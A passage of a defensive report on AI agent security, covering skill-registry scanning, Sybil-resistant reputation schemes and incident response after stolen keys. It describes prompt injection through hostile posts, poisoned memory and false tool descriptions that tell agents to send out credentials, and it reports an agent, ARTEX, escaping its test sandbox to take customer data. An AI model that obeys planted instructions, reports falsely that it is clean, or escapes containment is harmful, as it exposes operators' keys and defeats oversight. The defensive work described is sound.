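Even a good scanner produces mostly false alarms if malicious skills are rare. Suppose a registry has 10,000 skills, 200 of them (2%) malicious, and a scanner catches 90% of the malicious skills but wrongly flags 3% of the honest ones. It would flag 180 malicious skills and 294 honest ones.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious skills | 180 | 20 | 200 |
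| Honest skills | 294 | 9,506 | 9,800 |
| Total | 474 | 9,526 | 10,000 |

Of the 474 alarms, 180 (38%) are correct, so a registry that banned every flagged publisher would ban more honest authors than attackers. The proportion of correct alarms is *pr* / (*pr* + (1 − *p*)*f*), where *p* is the share of skills that are malicious, *r* is the share of malicious skills that the scanner catches, and *f* is the share of honest skills that it wrongly flags. If only 0.2% of the skills were malicious, less than 6% of the same scanner's alarms would be correct.

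A skill that passes is still much safer than one picked at random. Only 20 of the 9,526 unflagged skills are malicious, about 0.2%, compared with 2% of all skills. But this calculation assumes that attackers don't adapt. The 20 missed skills could include those from every attacker who tested against the scanner first, and those attackers may be the most capable.

ClawHub's data show the same effect. Of the 5,225 skills that VirusTotal flagged in the May snapshot, ClawScan classified only 150, or 2.9%, as malicious. It classified another 3,228 as suspicious, so many of the other flagged skills were still worth reading. The verdicts are automated, and the published data leave out the human checks that confirmed some skills as malicious, so these figures are only a rough guide.

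A second scanner helps, but the registry has to choose how to combine the two scanners' results. The next table assumes two equally good scanners that make their mistakes independently.

| Rule | True alarms | False alarms | Misses | Alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One scanner | 180 | 294 | 20 | 38% |
| Flag if either scanner does | 198 | 579 | 2 | 25% |
| Flag only if both do | 162 | 9 | 38 | 95% |

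Requiring both scanners to agree makes the alarms far more reliable but almost doubles the misses. This rule would work even worse on ClawHub, where the scanners look for different things and more than four in five flagged skills were flagged by only one scanner. A registry should therefore review any skill that either scanner flags, but require better evidence before accusing anyone.

If a person needs 15 minutes to review each alarm, 474 alarms take almost 120 hours and 777 take over 190. Reviewers can start with the skills that have the most users or the most access to keys, since a mistake there does the most harm.

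### A procedure for a shared audit

The registry should scan every upload before publishing it, because only the registry can keep a malicious one from being published. At least one outside group should scan the published skills with different tools and keep some of its detection rules private, so that attackers can't test against them. Agents can do much of this work, provided they hold no keys and can't remove anything.

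Auditors should also compare skills with one another. Etteib and colleagues found five groups of skills whose authors had no visible connection but used the same servers. One search for a known bad address can expose a whole group, even if each skill looks harmless by itself.

A published finding needs the same details as a warning on a forum, along with the scanner's name and version and the date of the scan. If a language model judged the file, the auditors should also name the model. They can keep the detection rule private, because readers can check the harmful line without knowing how the auditors found it. They should also list the files that the scanner skipped or couldn't read, so that nobody assumes those files are clean.

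Next, a reviewer who had no part in the discovery should try to reproduce it. The reviewer obtains the files, confirms the hash and reads the line in question. For the weather skill, a test run with a fake key would show the key in the outgoing data. Koc and colleagues consider such tests the most accurate evidence but too resource-intensive to run on every skill. A registry can still run them on the flagged ones.

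Running the same language model again is likely to repeat its mistake, so it isn't an independent check. The registry also has to archive removed skills so that reviewers can test the finding later.

If the evidence shows a theft, the registry can hide the skill immediately and settle the details later. A suspicious skill can stay available with a warning while someone reviews it. After a confirmed finding, the registry should first block the exact version. According to a copy of ClawHub's staff instructions on the skill registry Tessl, moderators can remove a single version and record their evidence, while a ban hides everything the account has published. A ban suits an account that exists to spread malware. It's a poor first response if someone may have stolen an honest publisher's account, because it also hides the publisher's unrelated work.

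Publishers need a way to appeal because so many alarms are wrong. OpenClaw's *Moderation and Account Safety* explains that the publisher of a blocked version can download the scan results, correct the problem and upload a new version. Banned publishers can use a separate appeal form, and ClawHub can lift a restriction after confirming a false alarm. Sharing the scan results is fair to honest publishers, but it also helps attackers adjust their skills to pass the scan. A limit on how often an account can resubmit would slow attackers and barely affect most honest publishers.

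Someone other than the first reviewer should decide the appeal and publish the reasons. Some cases will remain unclear. Etteib and colleagues' two reviewers both had several years of security experience but couldn't agree on a third of the skills they examined. The registry should label such skills as disputed and show both arguments, so that operators can decide for themselves.

The registry should rescan a skill whenever its files change, and rescan all skills whenever a scanner gets new rules or a new model. When a finding is confirmed, it should immediately search the whole registry for the same addresses, hashes and passages of text. Between these events, a daily scan like ClawHub's can catch files that antivirus companies have only just identified as malware. The daily scan also has to check linked pages, or it would miss an attack like AIR's.

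Each result should show its date and expire if nobody renews it. When a rescan changes a verdict from clean to malicious, the registry should notify everyone who installed the skill and include the hash of the bad version. Operators can then check that hash against their own copy's to see whether they need to treat their keys as stolen.

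## Building a reputation system that resists fake accounts

An operator who reads a warning about a skill, or an audit that clears one, still has to decide whether to believe whoever wrote it. Most platforms offer a karma score, vote total or download count as a guide, but these numbers are useful only if accounts are hard to steal and hard to create in bulk. In Moltbook's first week, accounts were easy to steal and to create in bulk, and on ClawHub one person could produce thousands of downloads.

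### Stolen and multiplied accounts on Moltbook

At the end of January 2026, the security company Wiz found a database key in the code that Moltbook's website sent to every visitor's browser. According to Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook*, such a key is harmless if the database has rules about who may read each row. Moltbook's database had no such rules, so anyone with the key could read and change everything in it.

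One table held about 1.5 million API tokens, the keys that agents use to log in to the forum. Anyone who copied an agent's token could post and send messages as that agent, and the best-known accounts were exposed too. Wiz could also edit agents' posts without a token, even after Moltbook had blocked access to the token table. Moltbook fixed the last flaw a little over three hours after Wiz's first message. Wiz doesn't report that anyone else used the access, but it questions the integrity of all posts, votes and karma from that period.

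Moltbook could have limited the damage by storing only a hash of each token. The server could still have checked a token when an agent presented it, but a copy of the table wouldn't have let anyone log in. Hashes wouldn't have prevented the edits. Readers could have detected them only if agents had signed their posts with a private key that the forum never held.

The database also listed about 17,000 owners, or one for every 88 agents. According to teiss, Moltbook's rules allowed each person one agent, but Wiz found no limit on registrations, so a short program could have created millions. The average doesn't describe a typical owner, because a few people may have registered most of the agents. The owner total isn't a reliable count of people either, since one person can open several owner accounts.

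Wiz published one agent's record, showing 502,223 karma points and 18 followers. The mismatch may have an innocent explanation, but a newcomer who saw only the karma would have thought the agent was one of the most trusted on the forum.

### Download counts on ClawHub

Jamieson O'Reilly, the security researcher who found the Moltbook fault independently of Wiz, had already tested ClawHub. 404 Media's *Silicon Valley’s Favorite New AI Agent Has Serious Security Flaws* describes how he published a skill with a backdoor to show how easily an attacker could do the same. He then raised its download count to more than 4,000. He told The Stack that ClawHub didn't limit the rate of requests or check for repeated downloads by the same person. The skill became the most downloaded on ClawHub, and developers in seven countries ran it, according to the blog ClawSouls.

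*Hijacking trust*, by the security company Silverfort, describes another flaw the company found in how ClawHub counted downloads. Silverfort's test skill reached first place in its category. VPN Central's *ClawHub flaw let attackers fake download counts and push a malicious skill* reports about 3,900 executions of the skill (not users) in six days, in more than 50 cities. It also explains that downloads raise a skill's score in the search results OpenClaw agents use. A false count can therefore influence an agent's choice of skill even if its operator never looks at the ranking.

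Even an accurate download count is weak evidence that a skill is good, because people download it before they know. ClawHub can stop O'Reilly's trick by limiting requests and counting each account once. An attacker would then need thousands of accounts to fake thousands of downloads.

### Why a platform can't just exclude fake accounts

In a Sybil attack, one party creates many false identities in order to outvote or out-vouch honest ones. Douceur, in *The Sybil Attack*, examined whether a network can prevent this without an authority that confirms who is who. A participant in such a network has two options. It can test each newcomer itself, for example with a puzzle that takes a lot of computing, or it can accept newcomers that existing members vouch for. Douceur proved that each option has two weaknesses:

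- An attacker with 100 times the resources of the weakest honest member can pass the test 100 times, because the test can't demand more than the weakest honest member can manage.
- If newcomers take the test at different times, even a weak attacker can create any number of identities by reusing the same computer for each.
- If *q* vouchers are enough for admission, an attacker who gets *q* identities accepted can use them to vouch for unlimited others.
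- If honest members don't coordinate their testing, a weak attacker can present a different identity to each group of *q* members. With 1,000 honest members and *q* = 10, that gives it 100 identities.

Douceur chose assumptions that favour the defender, such as that every message arrives and nobody can block the network. Even so, he concluded that these attacks are always possible without a central authority, except under conditions that no large system can meet.

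These results point to weaknesses in two ideas agents already use. Moltbook's puzzle for new posts can show that someone has access to a language model, but the same model can solve it for a thousand accounts. A provenance chain is a form of vouching, so an attacker with enough accounts can supply the author, the auditor and everyone who vouches for them.

The authority can be implicit. Douceur gives the example of a storage system that identified computers by their internet addresses and so depended on the organisation that allocates those addresses. Moltbook verifies owners through their email and X accounts, so the accuracy of its count of verified humans depends on how well X and the email providers prevent fake accounts. If either relaxes its rules, Moltbook's protection weakens even if Moltbook changes nothing.

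### EigenTrust

A platform can't keep out every fake account, but it can try to limit their influence. Kamvar, Schlosser and Garcia-Molina's *The EigenTrust Algorithm for Reputation Management in P2P Networks* describes a method designed for file-sharing networks, where malicious members answered requests with fake or infected files. The method gives a trusted member's opinion more weight than an unknown member's.

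Each member *i* first rates every member *j* it has dealt with. The rating *s*(*i*, *j*) is the number of satisfactory dealings minus the number of unsatisfactory ones. The method then converts the ratings into shares:

*c*(*i*, *j*) = max(*s*(*i*, *j*), 0) / the sum of max(*s*(*i*, *k*), 0) over all members *k*

Negative ratings count as zero, and the shares of trust each member gives out add up to 1, so a member can't gain influence by handing out enormous ratings.

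Next, the method calculates everyone's trust score *t* in repeated rounds. In each round, members pass their current score on to others according to their shares:

new *t*(*j*) = (1 − *a*) × [*c*(1, *j*) × *t*(1) + … + *c*(*n*, *j*) × *t*(*n*)] + *a* × *p*(*j*)

The last term gives trust to the pre-trusted members, a few accounts that the designers have good reason to trust, such as the network's founders. The value *p* is divided among these members and is zero for everyone else. The constant *a*, between 0 and 1, sets what fraction of all trust returns to them in each round.

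Kamvar and colleagues compare the scores to a walk through the network. At each step, the walker usually moves to someone the current member trusts, but sometimes jumps back to a pre-trusted member. A member's score is the share of time the walker spends at that member. The jumps keep the walker from getting trapped in a ring of accounts that praise only one another.

In simulations with up to 70% malicious members acting independently, about 10% of downloads were fake. Kamvar and colleagues attributed most of these to honest members' mistakes, such as sharing a bad file they had forgotten to delete. The simulations assumed that the network calculated the scores correctly. In the version where members calculate one another's scores, a group with more than 40% of the accounts could falsify the result. A forum or registry that calculates the scores on its own server avoids this weakness, but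 its users have to trust the server.

### A network small enough to calculate by hand

Suppose a forum has three honest agents, A, B and C, who praise one another. C also praises M, who once gave it a useful tip. M is an attacker and registers three fake accounts. The attacker's four accounts praise one another but none of the honest agents.

In a simple vote count, A, B and C have two votes each. M has four, one from C and three from the fakes. Each fake has three votes, so even the fakes, which no honest agent has dealt with, rank above every honest agent.

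EigenTrust without pre-trusted members does even worse. All seven accounts start with 1/7 of the trust, or 14.3%. A and B each split their trust equally between two agents, and C splits its trust equally among three. In the first round, A receives half of B's share and a third of C's, which is 7.1% + 4.8% = 11.9%. B also gets 11.9%, while C stays at 14.3%, with half of A's share and half of B's. The honest agents' total falls from 42.9% to 38.1% because a third of C's trust goes to M and the attacker's accounts send none back. Their total is 11.9% after ten rounds and less than 1% after 30, and eventually the attacker holds all the trust.

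If C had never praised M, the two groups would have kept their starting shares of trust. But an attacker with 97 accounts against three would still have held 97% of it.

Now let A be the only pre-trusted member, with *a* = 0.2, so that a fifth of all trust returns to A in each round. The attacker's accounts together gain 5.5% of all trust per round through C's praise and lose a fifth of what they hold. The gain and loss balance when the accounts hold 27.6% of all trust, since a fifth of 27.6% is 5.5%. This calculation doesn't depend on the number of fake accounts, so M and its fakes would hold 27.6% in total whether there were three fakes or 3,000.

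| Account | Votes | EigenTrust without pre-trusted members | EigenTrust with A pre-trusted |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 0% | 33.0% |
| B | 2 | 0% | 18.7% |
| C | 2 | 0% | 20.7% |
| M | 4 | 25% | 10.2% |
| Each fake | 3 | 25% | 5.8% |

Pre-trusted members limit how much the attacker, M, can gain from fake accounts, but they don't remove the gain entirely. If M had no fake accounts and praised nobody, its score would be 7.1%. If M had one fake account and the two praised only each other, M's score would be 15.3%.

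The results also depend heavily on who the pre-trusted members are. If the forum had chosen C, the agent that praised M, the attacker's accounts would have held 41.4% of the trust, and M would have ranked second. Kamvar and colleagues call the pre-trusted members essential and recommend choosing very few. For a forum, the best candidates are people or organisations that have a reputation to lose elsewhere, and they should vouch only for accounts they have examined.

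### Why a fair-looking score can't work

Cheng and Friedman (2005), in *Sybilproof reputation mechanisms*, proved that no symmetric reputation score can resist Sybil attacks. Traupman defines a score as symmetric if relabeling the members leaves their scores unchanged. A vote count is symmetric, and so is EigenTrust without pre-trusted members. A forum might prefer such a score because treating everyone by the same rule seems fairer.

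The small network shows why. The attacker can copy all of it, creating a false A, B and C who praise one another exactly as the real ones do. A symmetric measure depends only on the pattern of praise, which is the same in both networks, so it must give the false A the same score as the real one. The attacker then owns an account that ranks with the best. Loiseau's lecture slides, *Network Economics* (2016), cite a stronger version in which no symmetric measure is safe even if the attacker can add only one account.

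An asymmetric measure avoids this by starting from a particular member. One such measure treats trust as water flowing through pipes. Each act of praise is a pipe with a limited capacity, and an account's score is the most water that can flow to it from the starting member. If each pipe in the example carries one unit, two units can flow from A to B, one directly and one through C. Only one unit can reach M, because C's praise is the only pipe into the attacker's group. The attacker can't raise that limit by adding pipes between its own accounts.

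Loiseau distinguishes between protecting scores and protecting ranks. With the flow measure, nobody can raise their own score by adding fake accounts, but they may still be able to improve their rank. For example, if an attacker is one of two accounts vouching for an honest agent, it can withdraw its support, and the honest agent may drop below it. PathRank, which also depends on the paths from a chosen starting member, protects both score and rank.

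The drawback is that an agent no longer has one score for everybody. A's view of M may differ from B's, and a forum that publishes a single ranking has to choose a starting point for all its users. *MeritRank* (Nasrulin, Ishmaev and Pouwelse, 2022) examines the trade-offs in making a reputation system that works for many purposes, needs no trusted party and resists Sybil attacks. It aims to tolerate such attacks rather than prevent them. A personal starting point is an advantage for an individual operator, who can begin with the few people and auditors they already have reason to trust.

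### ERC-8004 in use

The largest current attempt to give agents a public reputation is *ERC-8004* (De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis, 2025), a standard for blockchains, which are public ledgers that many computers keep jointly. It proposes three registries. The identity registry gives each agent a permanent number that links to a description of its services. The reputation registry records what clients think of an agent. The validation registry is for independent checks of an agent's work, for instance by validators who put up a deposit and rerun the job.

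The identity and reputation registries opened on Ethereum on 29 January 2026 and on BNB Smart Chain and Base a few days later. In *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026) collected every entry up to 13 May and found no working validation registry on any of the three blockchains. They identified probable Sybil accounts by looking for reviewers whose wallets had received their first money from the same source.

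| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Agents with a valid description and a working service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Reviewers flagged as probable Sybils | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Rated agents with no reviews left after removing theirs | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
| Median cost of submitting a review | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |

At these prices, $100 buys about 1,800 reviews on Ethereum and 37,000 on Base. An attacker rarely needs that many, because on all three blockchains, one review with the highest score lifted the median rated agent above 90, a typical threshold for trust. Bad reviews cost the same as good ones, so an attacker can destroy a competitor's score just as cheaply.

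The flagged shares are less certain than the prices, because a company may legitimately fund its employees' wallets from one account, making them look like a coordinated group. But the conclusion doesn't depend on the flags. More than 98% of the reviews contained neither proof of payment nor a link to a task, so a reader can't tell whether the reviewer used the agent. The scores also measure different things, such as uptime and success rate, so it doesn't make sense to average them.

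The registry stops an agent's owner and operators from reviewing it, but the owner can still review it from another wallet. The 2025 draft required an agent to authorise each client before the client could leave feedback. That rule would have done little against false praise, because attackers would authorise their own accounts, and it would have let a dishonest agent block feedback from its critics.

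Registrations have kept growing, passing 550,000 by October 2026, according to *AgentValve* (Zhang, Luo and Kate, 2026). Judging by the May figures, registrations seem to be a poor measure of how many agents are working or trustworthy.

### Limiting the loss instead of predicting behaviour

AgentValve applies the idea of flow to payments between agents. Each agent decides how much money it would risk on another, and this amount is the capacity of the link between them. A payment can go ahead only if the paths from payer to recipient have enough free capacity. The system reserves that capacity until the payer reports the result. A good or neutral report releases it, and a bad one removes it permanently.

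Suppose honest agents have two connections to an attacker's accounts, each worth $10. They can lose at most $20 in total, even if the attacker adds thousands of accounts that claim to trust one another with $1,000 each. Zhang, Luo and Kate tested a prototype with up to 10,000 fake identities, using a network based on real Ethereum transactions, and losses stayed within the limit. Approving an ordinary payment cost between $0.04 and $0.21. The limit follows from the mathematics, so the test mainly confirms that the program works. The protection also depends on how carefully real agents choose whom to trust, which the test didn't measure.

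The method suits payments better than skills. An agent that risks $10 on a stranger's service loses at most $10, but if it installs a stranger's skill, an infostealer can take every key on the machine. A registry can still apply part of the method by limiting how many agents may install an unknown publisher's skill in its first week. The limit wouldn't protect the first victims, but it would give reviewers time to find malicious code before thousands more agents installed it.

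### Deposits

A platform can also make identities expensive by requiring a deposit that the owner loses for misconduct. This gets around one of Douceur's results, that an attacker can reuse a computer for one puzzle after another, because money deposited for one account stays locked up and can't pay for the next. If Moltbook had required a $5 deposit per agent, an honest operator with one agent would have tied up $5, while 1.5 million accounts would have required $7.5 million.

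The same $5 would hardly deter someone who needs only 20 accounts to push a skill up the rankings, and it would do nothing to stop a malicious publisher with one account. A deposit makes an attack unprofitable only if *q* × *D* is greater than *G*, where *D* is the deposit, *q* is the chance of losing it, and *G* is the expected gain. If an attacker expects to earn $5,000 and the registry catches half of all attackers, the deposit has to exceed $10,000, which few hobbyists would put down to publish a free skill.

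Somebody also has to decide when an owner loses the deposit. De Rossi and colleagues leave the rules and penalties to whoever builds a validation service, and Xiong and colleagues found no such service on the three blockchains they studied, so there is no good evidence yet of how well deposits work among agents. A small deposit to deter mass registration seems worth trying, provided accusers never receive the money, since that would reward false accusations.

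### Accounts tied to verified people

A limit on the number of agents per person would do more than a deposit to stop one party from running thousands of accounts, if the platform could enforce it. Requiring an email address and an X account is not enough to enforce it, because one person can have many of each. A stricter check, such as requiring an identity document, costs more and excludes people who can't or won't provide one.

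Even a perfect check that a person is behind each account can't stop people from selling or lending their verified accounts. Some honest operators also have good reasons to run several agents. A platform could let each person run any number of agents but give those agents a single shared vote. The extra agents could then still be used for work, but not to inflate a score.

Most forums and registries would probably do best to combine several inexpensive measures. The platform can let anyone join but count votes only from accounts with a deposit or a verified owner. It can calculate scores from a short public list of pre-trusted members and let operators replace that list with their own. Each review should name the exact version of the skill and include evidence that the reviewer used it. The platform should show who vouches for a publisher as well as the score, because an operator can judge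 three known names better than a total of 4,000 votes.

A high score should then decide how soon someone reviews a skill, and never whether the skill can skip the review.

### Where a good system can still fail

An attacker can behave well for months to build trust and then abuse it. Kamvar and colleagues considered a version of this in which some accounts share only good files and use their reputation to raise the scores of others that share bad ones. The publisher of bob-p2p may have planned something similar with its image-generation skill. A reputation score can't reveal such a plan in advance because it is calculated from past behaviour. The best defence is to limit what an account can do with a good record. The protocol in *Provably Manipulation-Resistant Reputation Systems* limits the damage that each malicious member can do, and the worst-case loss to each user grows more slowly than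 the number of interactions. On a skill registry, the equivalent is to review every new version, no matter who published it, and release it to a few users first.

False accusations are a danger to any system that acts on complaints. EigenTrust is fairly robust against them because it counts a negative rating as zero, so accusers can only withdraw their own trust, and a new fake account has none to withdraw. But this also means the method can't distinguish a known thief from a stranger, as Kamvar and colleagues acknowledge, so a registry also needs a separate record of confirmed findings. In AgentValve, an attacker can use false complaints to destroy trust between honest agents only after paying honest agents for real services. If paths may have at most four steps, an attacker who has paid them $10 can destroy no more than $30 of that trust.

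Newcomers have no history, and a system that ignores them will end up serving only its founders. If it trusts them too easily, anyone with a bad record can escape it by opening a new account, which researchers call whitewashing. Loiseau's slides mention an entry fee as a remedy. EigenTrust gives members with a score of zero a 10% chance of being chosen for a download, so that they can build a reputation. That is reasonable when the worst outcome is a useless file, but an operator shouldn't install one skill in ten from strangers. A registry can instead set aside a tenth of its reviewers' time for unknown publishers, who can then earn their first good report without putting anyone's keys at risk.

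An honest agent can also lose control of its account, and whoever takes it over inherits its reputation. On ERC-8004, an owner can even sell an agent's identity, because it is a transferable token. The blockchain records the transfer, so readers can disregard earlier reviews, but a theft leaves no such record. The platform can reduce the damage by requiring a second key, stored away from the agent, for actions that affect many others, such as publishing a new version or vouching for someone. It can also pause an account's vouching for a few days after its key, email address or owner changes. The delay will annoy honest owners, but they seldom need to vouch for anyone urgently.

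Every measure that ties accounts to people makes a leak more harmful. Moltbook's open database exposed the email addresses of agents' owners, a table of identity verifications and 4,060 private conversations between agents, some of which contained plain-text OpenAI keys in a valid format. ERC-8004 creates a different problem because clients can mark a review as revoked but can't delete it, so anyone can still read it.

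A platform can count its members without knowing who they are. A separate verifier could check each person once and give them a code that works on only one platform. The platform would then know that each code belongs to a different person, but a thief who copied its database would find no names or email addresses. The verifier would still hold that information, making it an attractive target, so it should delete identity documents after checking them. For operators who don't want to identify themselves to anyone, the platform can accept a deposit instead.

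## Responding to a stolen key or a compromised agent

Some attacks will get past every review, limit and reputation score, so an operator should plan how to respond when a canary is triggered or a bill includes requests the agent never made. The order of the steps matters because cleaning up too early destroys evidence, and new keys issued too early may be stolen too.

1. Stop the agent and disconnect its machine.
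2. Revoke its keys from a clean machine.
3. Preserve the logs.
4. Find out what each key reached.
5. Remove the skill.
6. Inspect memory, instruction files and scheduled tasks for planted changes.
7. Rebuild the machine.
8. Issue new, narrower keys.

### Stopping the agent and revoking its keys

Closing the chat doesn't stop an OpenClaw agent, because the heartbeat starts it again within the hour. The operator has to stop the program and also disconnect the machine from the network, since an infostealer runs separately from the agent. An operator who runs the agent on a virtual machine can save a snapshot first to preserve the evidence.

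The operator should stop the agent first, because this takes seconds and a deceived agent that keeps running can request new tokens or overwrite its own logs. Stopping it doesn't prevent a thief from using keys they have already copied, so the operator should start revoking keys immediately afterwards. If the operator can't reach the machine quickly, they should start revoking keys before stopping the agent.

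An operator revokes a key by cancelling it with the service that issued it. Creating a new key usually leaves the old one working. According to Help Net Security's *ARTEX goes from pentesting tool to attacker staple in three months* (2026), Microsoft and GitGuardian, a company that searches for leaked secrets, recommend revoking any key exposed in a public repository without waiting for signs of misuse, and GitGuardian would start with the keys that have the most access. It makes sense to revoke every key a compromised agent could read just as promptly, because a thief can try them quickly. Computertrends reported that the visitor to Amazon's decoy server tested its stolen credentials within ten seconds.

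The operator should do this on a machine that neither the agent nor the skill has touched. Logging in to the issuer's website from an infected computer could give the attacker the password or the login session, which they could use to create more keys. The operator should also end all other sessions, change the password and cancel any key they don't recognise. Cloudflare's *API token template URLs* lists a permission for managing API tokens, so a thief who steals a token with that permission could create another before the owner revokes the first.

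Revoking a key breaks everything that depends on it, so people hesitate to do it. The decision is easier if they already have a list of which programs use which key. Even without a list, it's usually better to revoke the key and accept an outage, which ends as soon as the operator can safely install a new one.

### Preserving logs and finding what each key reached

Gridinsoft's *AI Token Jacking* recommends disabling the key first, then preserving the logs, then tracing the leak. It cites a Unit 42 case in which unauthorised use of a key cost nearly $1 million before the victim contained it. At that scale, a few minutes' delay in disabling the key adds a lot to the bill, while logs on a disconnected machine can usually wait that long.

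The operator should copy the agent's transcripts, the command history, the gateway and network logs, and the issuer's usage records to another machine before cleaning anything, because removing a skill or reinstalling a system destroys evidence. They should also keep the skill's whole folder and its hashes, so that others can examine exactly what the agent installed.

The next task is to search each issuer's records for everything done with the key. Searching by the sender's address would miss too much. The security company Sysdig recorded an intrusion in which an agent sent 12 calls to a cloud service from 11 addresses in 22 seconds. According to Help Net Security, better signs to look for are one source logging in under several program identities, or one program requesting access to several services in quick succession.

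A key may also give access to more than its owner intended. On 20 October 2026, attackers stole a credential from Railway, the hosting company that PocketOS used. Railway had created the credential for tasks such as uploading software images, but an internal workflow system also accepted it, according to iTnews' *App hoster Railway attackers ran up US$740,000 on stolen AI keys*. This gave the attackers a copy of Railway's source code, where they found a second mistake that led them to a credential for decrypting customers' stored keys. An investigator who checked only the image uploads would have missed almost all of the attack.

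The search should include keys outside the main system. Infosecurity Magazine's *Attackers Steal METR API Key and Burn $600,000 in AI Credits* describes how METR, which evaluates AI models, lost a key through an app on a researcher's personal cloud server. The models' developer had supplied the credits free, so $600,000 is their commercial value, not what METR paid.

### Cleaning memory and instruction files

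Deleting a malicious skill's folder doesn't remove other software the skill may have installed or undo changes it may have made to what the agent reads at startup. The attacks described in earlier sections suggest where an operator can look for both.

| Where to look | What an attacker may have left | Example |
|---|---|---|
| HEARTBEAT.md | A line telling the agent to obey a stranger's page or post | Irregular's analysis of a hostile Moltbook post |
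| System prompt and files such as CLAUDE.md | A new purpose, or false rules for approving code | The skill "moltbookagent" |
| The agent program's settings | A command that runs in every session, or a new address for the model provider | The skill "project-init" |
| Skills folder | An extra skill, or a command that downloads new versions | MoltX's two-hourly refresh |
| Long-term memory | An instruction stored as if it were a fact | The memory flaw in Amazon's AgentCore |
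| The operating system | Scheduled tasks, startup programs or new login keys | The fake updaters on ClawHub |

Tool servers need checking too. Computertrends reports that in August 2026 someone tried to add false tool descriptions to one of Amazon's decoy servers. The descriptions contained hidden instructions that would have made a connected agent send its credentials to an outside server. The attacker was apparently only testing the method and never activated them. If they had been active on a real server, every agent that connected would have read them, including one that its operator had just cleaned.

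The compromised agent shouldn't inspect itself, because the planted text can include an instruction to report that everything is fine. The operator should use the logs to find when the attack began, then compare each instruction file with a copy from before that date. Restoring the old copy is safer than editing the current one, because the operator may mistake an attacker's sentence for their own.

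An agent's memory is harder to restore, because it changes every day and an old copy lacks useful notes. The operator can restore the last version from before the attack, read the later entries as plain text, and copy back only those they can trace to their own requests. If there are too many to read, it is better to discard them all. The agent should also start a new session, because the old conversation may still contain the hostile text.

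### Rebuilding before issuing new keys

A search for planted changes can miss some, so if any unknown program ran, the operator should reinstall the operating system and the agent from their original sources. They should then install skills from the reviewed copies and bring over only documents and instruction files they have checked. Restoring a full backup made after the attack began could bring the malware back. If the logs show that the agent read a hostile post but ran nothing, restoring its files and starting a new session may be enough.

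The new keys come last, because an agent that is still compromised will leak them as it did the old ones. Bot Mutiny's *Northflank Tells Customers to Rotate All Secrets After Breach* (2026) reports that Northflank, another hosting company, told customers after its October breach to assume the attackers had decrypted every stored key. Its engineers made their first repair 19 minutes after the alert and were still making repairs an hour after that. A customer who stored a replacement key there during that time might have lost that one too.

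Customers in that position should cancel the old key immediately but not store a new one until the platform confirms that the attackers are out. The wait can be long. Railway needed 26 hours to contain its intrusion, according to TechRadar's *Cloud hosting firm Railway says recent breach leads to $740,000*.

Before restoring real keys, the operator can run the rebuilt agent for a few days with no valuable keys and a canary credential, a fake key that triggers an alert when someone tries to use it. An alert would show that the machine isn't clean before any valuable key is exposed, but the absence of one is only weak evidence that the machine is safe. Each real key should then have fewer permissions than the one it replaces, an expiry date, and a spending cap where the provider offers one.

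### Cloudflare's ARTEX case

Cloudflare, which runs websites and programs for other companies on its own network, investigated a theft in which the lack of such limits mattered. Cloudflare's *Adapting to AI penetration testing orchestrators* (13 November 2026) describes platforms like ARTEX as effective tools for attacking exposed systems.

This is the case mentioned earlier, in which attackers used a token with no address restriction or rate limit to send about 400 requests for database dumps (complete copies of a database) in an hour. According to Columbus Post, the token applied to the whole account and came from a compromised build system, which automatically tests and publishes a company's code. The attackers also created Workers, small programs that run on Cloudflare's servers, and tried to keep their access.

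Four hundred requests an hour is one every nine seconds. The table shows what different measures could have changed, assuming the requests came at an even pace. The limit of 20 an hour is hypothetical.

| Measure | What it would have stopped | What it would have left |
|---|---|---|
| Disconnecting the build system | Further theft from that system | Every request made elsewhere with the copied token |
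| Revoking the token after ten minutes | About 333 of the 400 requests | About 67 requests, and any Workers already running |
| Accepting the token only from the build system's address | Requests from the attackers' own machines | Requests sent through the build system |
| Allowing 20 dump requests an hour | 380 requests | 20 requests, any of which could copy a whole database |
| Limiting the token to the one Worker it had to publish | New Workers, and databases that this Worker didn't use | Tampering with that Worker and its data |
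| Deleting unknown Workers | Programs the attackers had planted | Data already copied |

Of the response steps, quick revocation would have helped most. But narrower permissions would probably have prevented more harm, since one successful dump can be as damaging as 400. Cloudflare's *Give every teammate and agent the right level of access* (2026) announced in September that customers could restrict agents and build systems to individual Workers. An owner whose token still covers the whole account should replace it without waiting for a theft.

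Revoking the token wouldn't have removed the planted Workers. Because nobody confirmed whether the dumps had succeeded, the owner should also check the database's logs for large transfers. If those logs are missing, it's safest to treat the data as stolen and replace any keys stored in it.

### Telling the issuer, the registry and other operators

An operator should report the theft to the key's issuer on the same day, partly because a refund may depend on it. Thieves ran up about $740,000 in charges with the keys from Railway. iTnews reports that Amazon and Google had begun refunds, OpenAI was considering each claim separately, and OpenRouter, which resells access to many models, refused under its terms of service. Railway promised to cover what the providers didn't. The issuer can also check whether other customers' keys are in use at the addresses where the stolen key was used, which no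 single victim can do.

A report to the registry and a public warning both need the same evidence as any other warning about a skill, plus when the agent installed the skill and when someone first misused the key. Neither should include the key, even after revocation, because readers can't easily tell whether it still works.

Many people who installed the skill will never read a forum warning, so the registry should contact them directly. The notice should state which versions were malicious and for how long, and it should contain no command or download, because attackers will imitate it. It also has to distinguish possible from confirmed exposure. Railway, for example, said that at most 100,000 customer workspaces could have lost keys.

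An operator whose own agent caused the harm has the same duty to report. In autumn 2026, a researcher was testing an agent called ARTEX when it escaped its isolated environment and took customer data from WorkOS, a company that makes tools for developers. WorkOS's monitoring had not flagged the activity. Help Net Security reports that the researcher came forward and deleted the data, and that WorkOS then replaced its credentials and took its internal tools off the internet.

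Some alarms are false. PHP Boy Scout's *The addresses had no dates* (2026) describes how the writer saw a token for publishing software in use on four unfamiliar machines, then discovered two hours later that the machines were his own. He kept his suspicion in proportion and fixed a real weakness along the way. An operator who has already published an accusation should correct it in the original post, notify the registry and everyone who received the warning, and explain the mistake. Agents may have saved the accusation in memory, so the correction should name the skill and version as precisely as the accusation did.

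### How an issuer can revoke a key found in public

If a key appears in a public file, its issuer may be able to revoke it before the owner notices. A code-hosting site such as GitHub searches new files for text in a known key format and sends any match to the issuer. The issuer checks its records and, if the key is valid, can revoke it and tell the owner.

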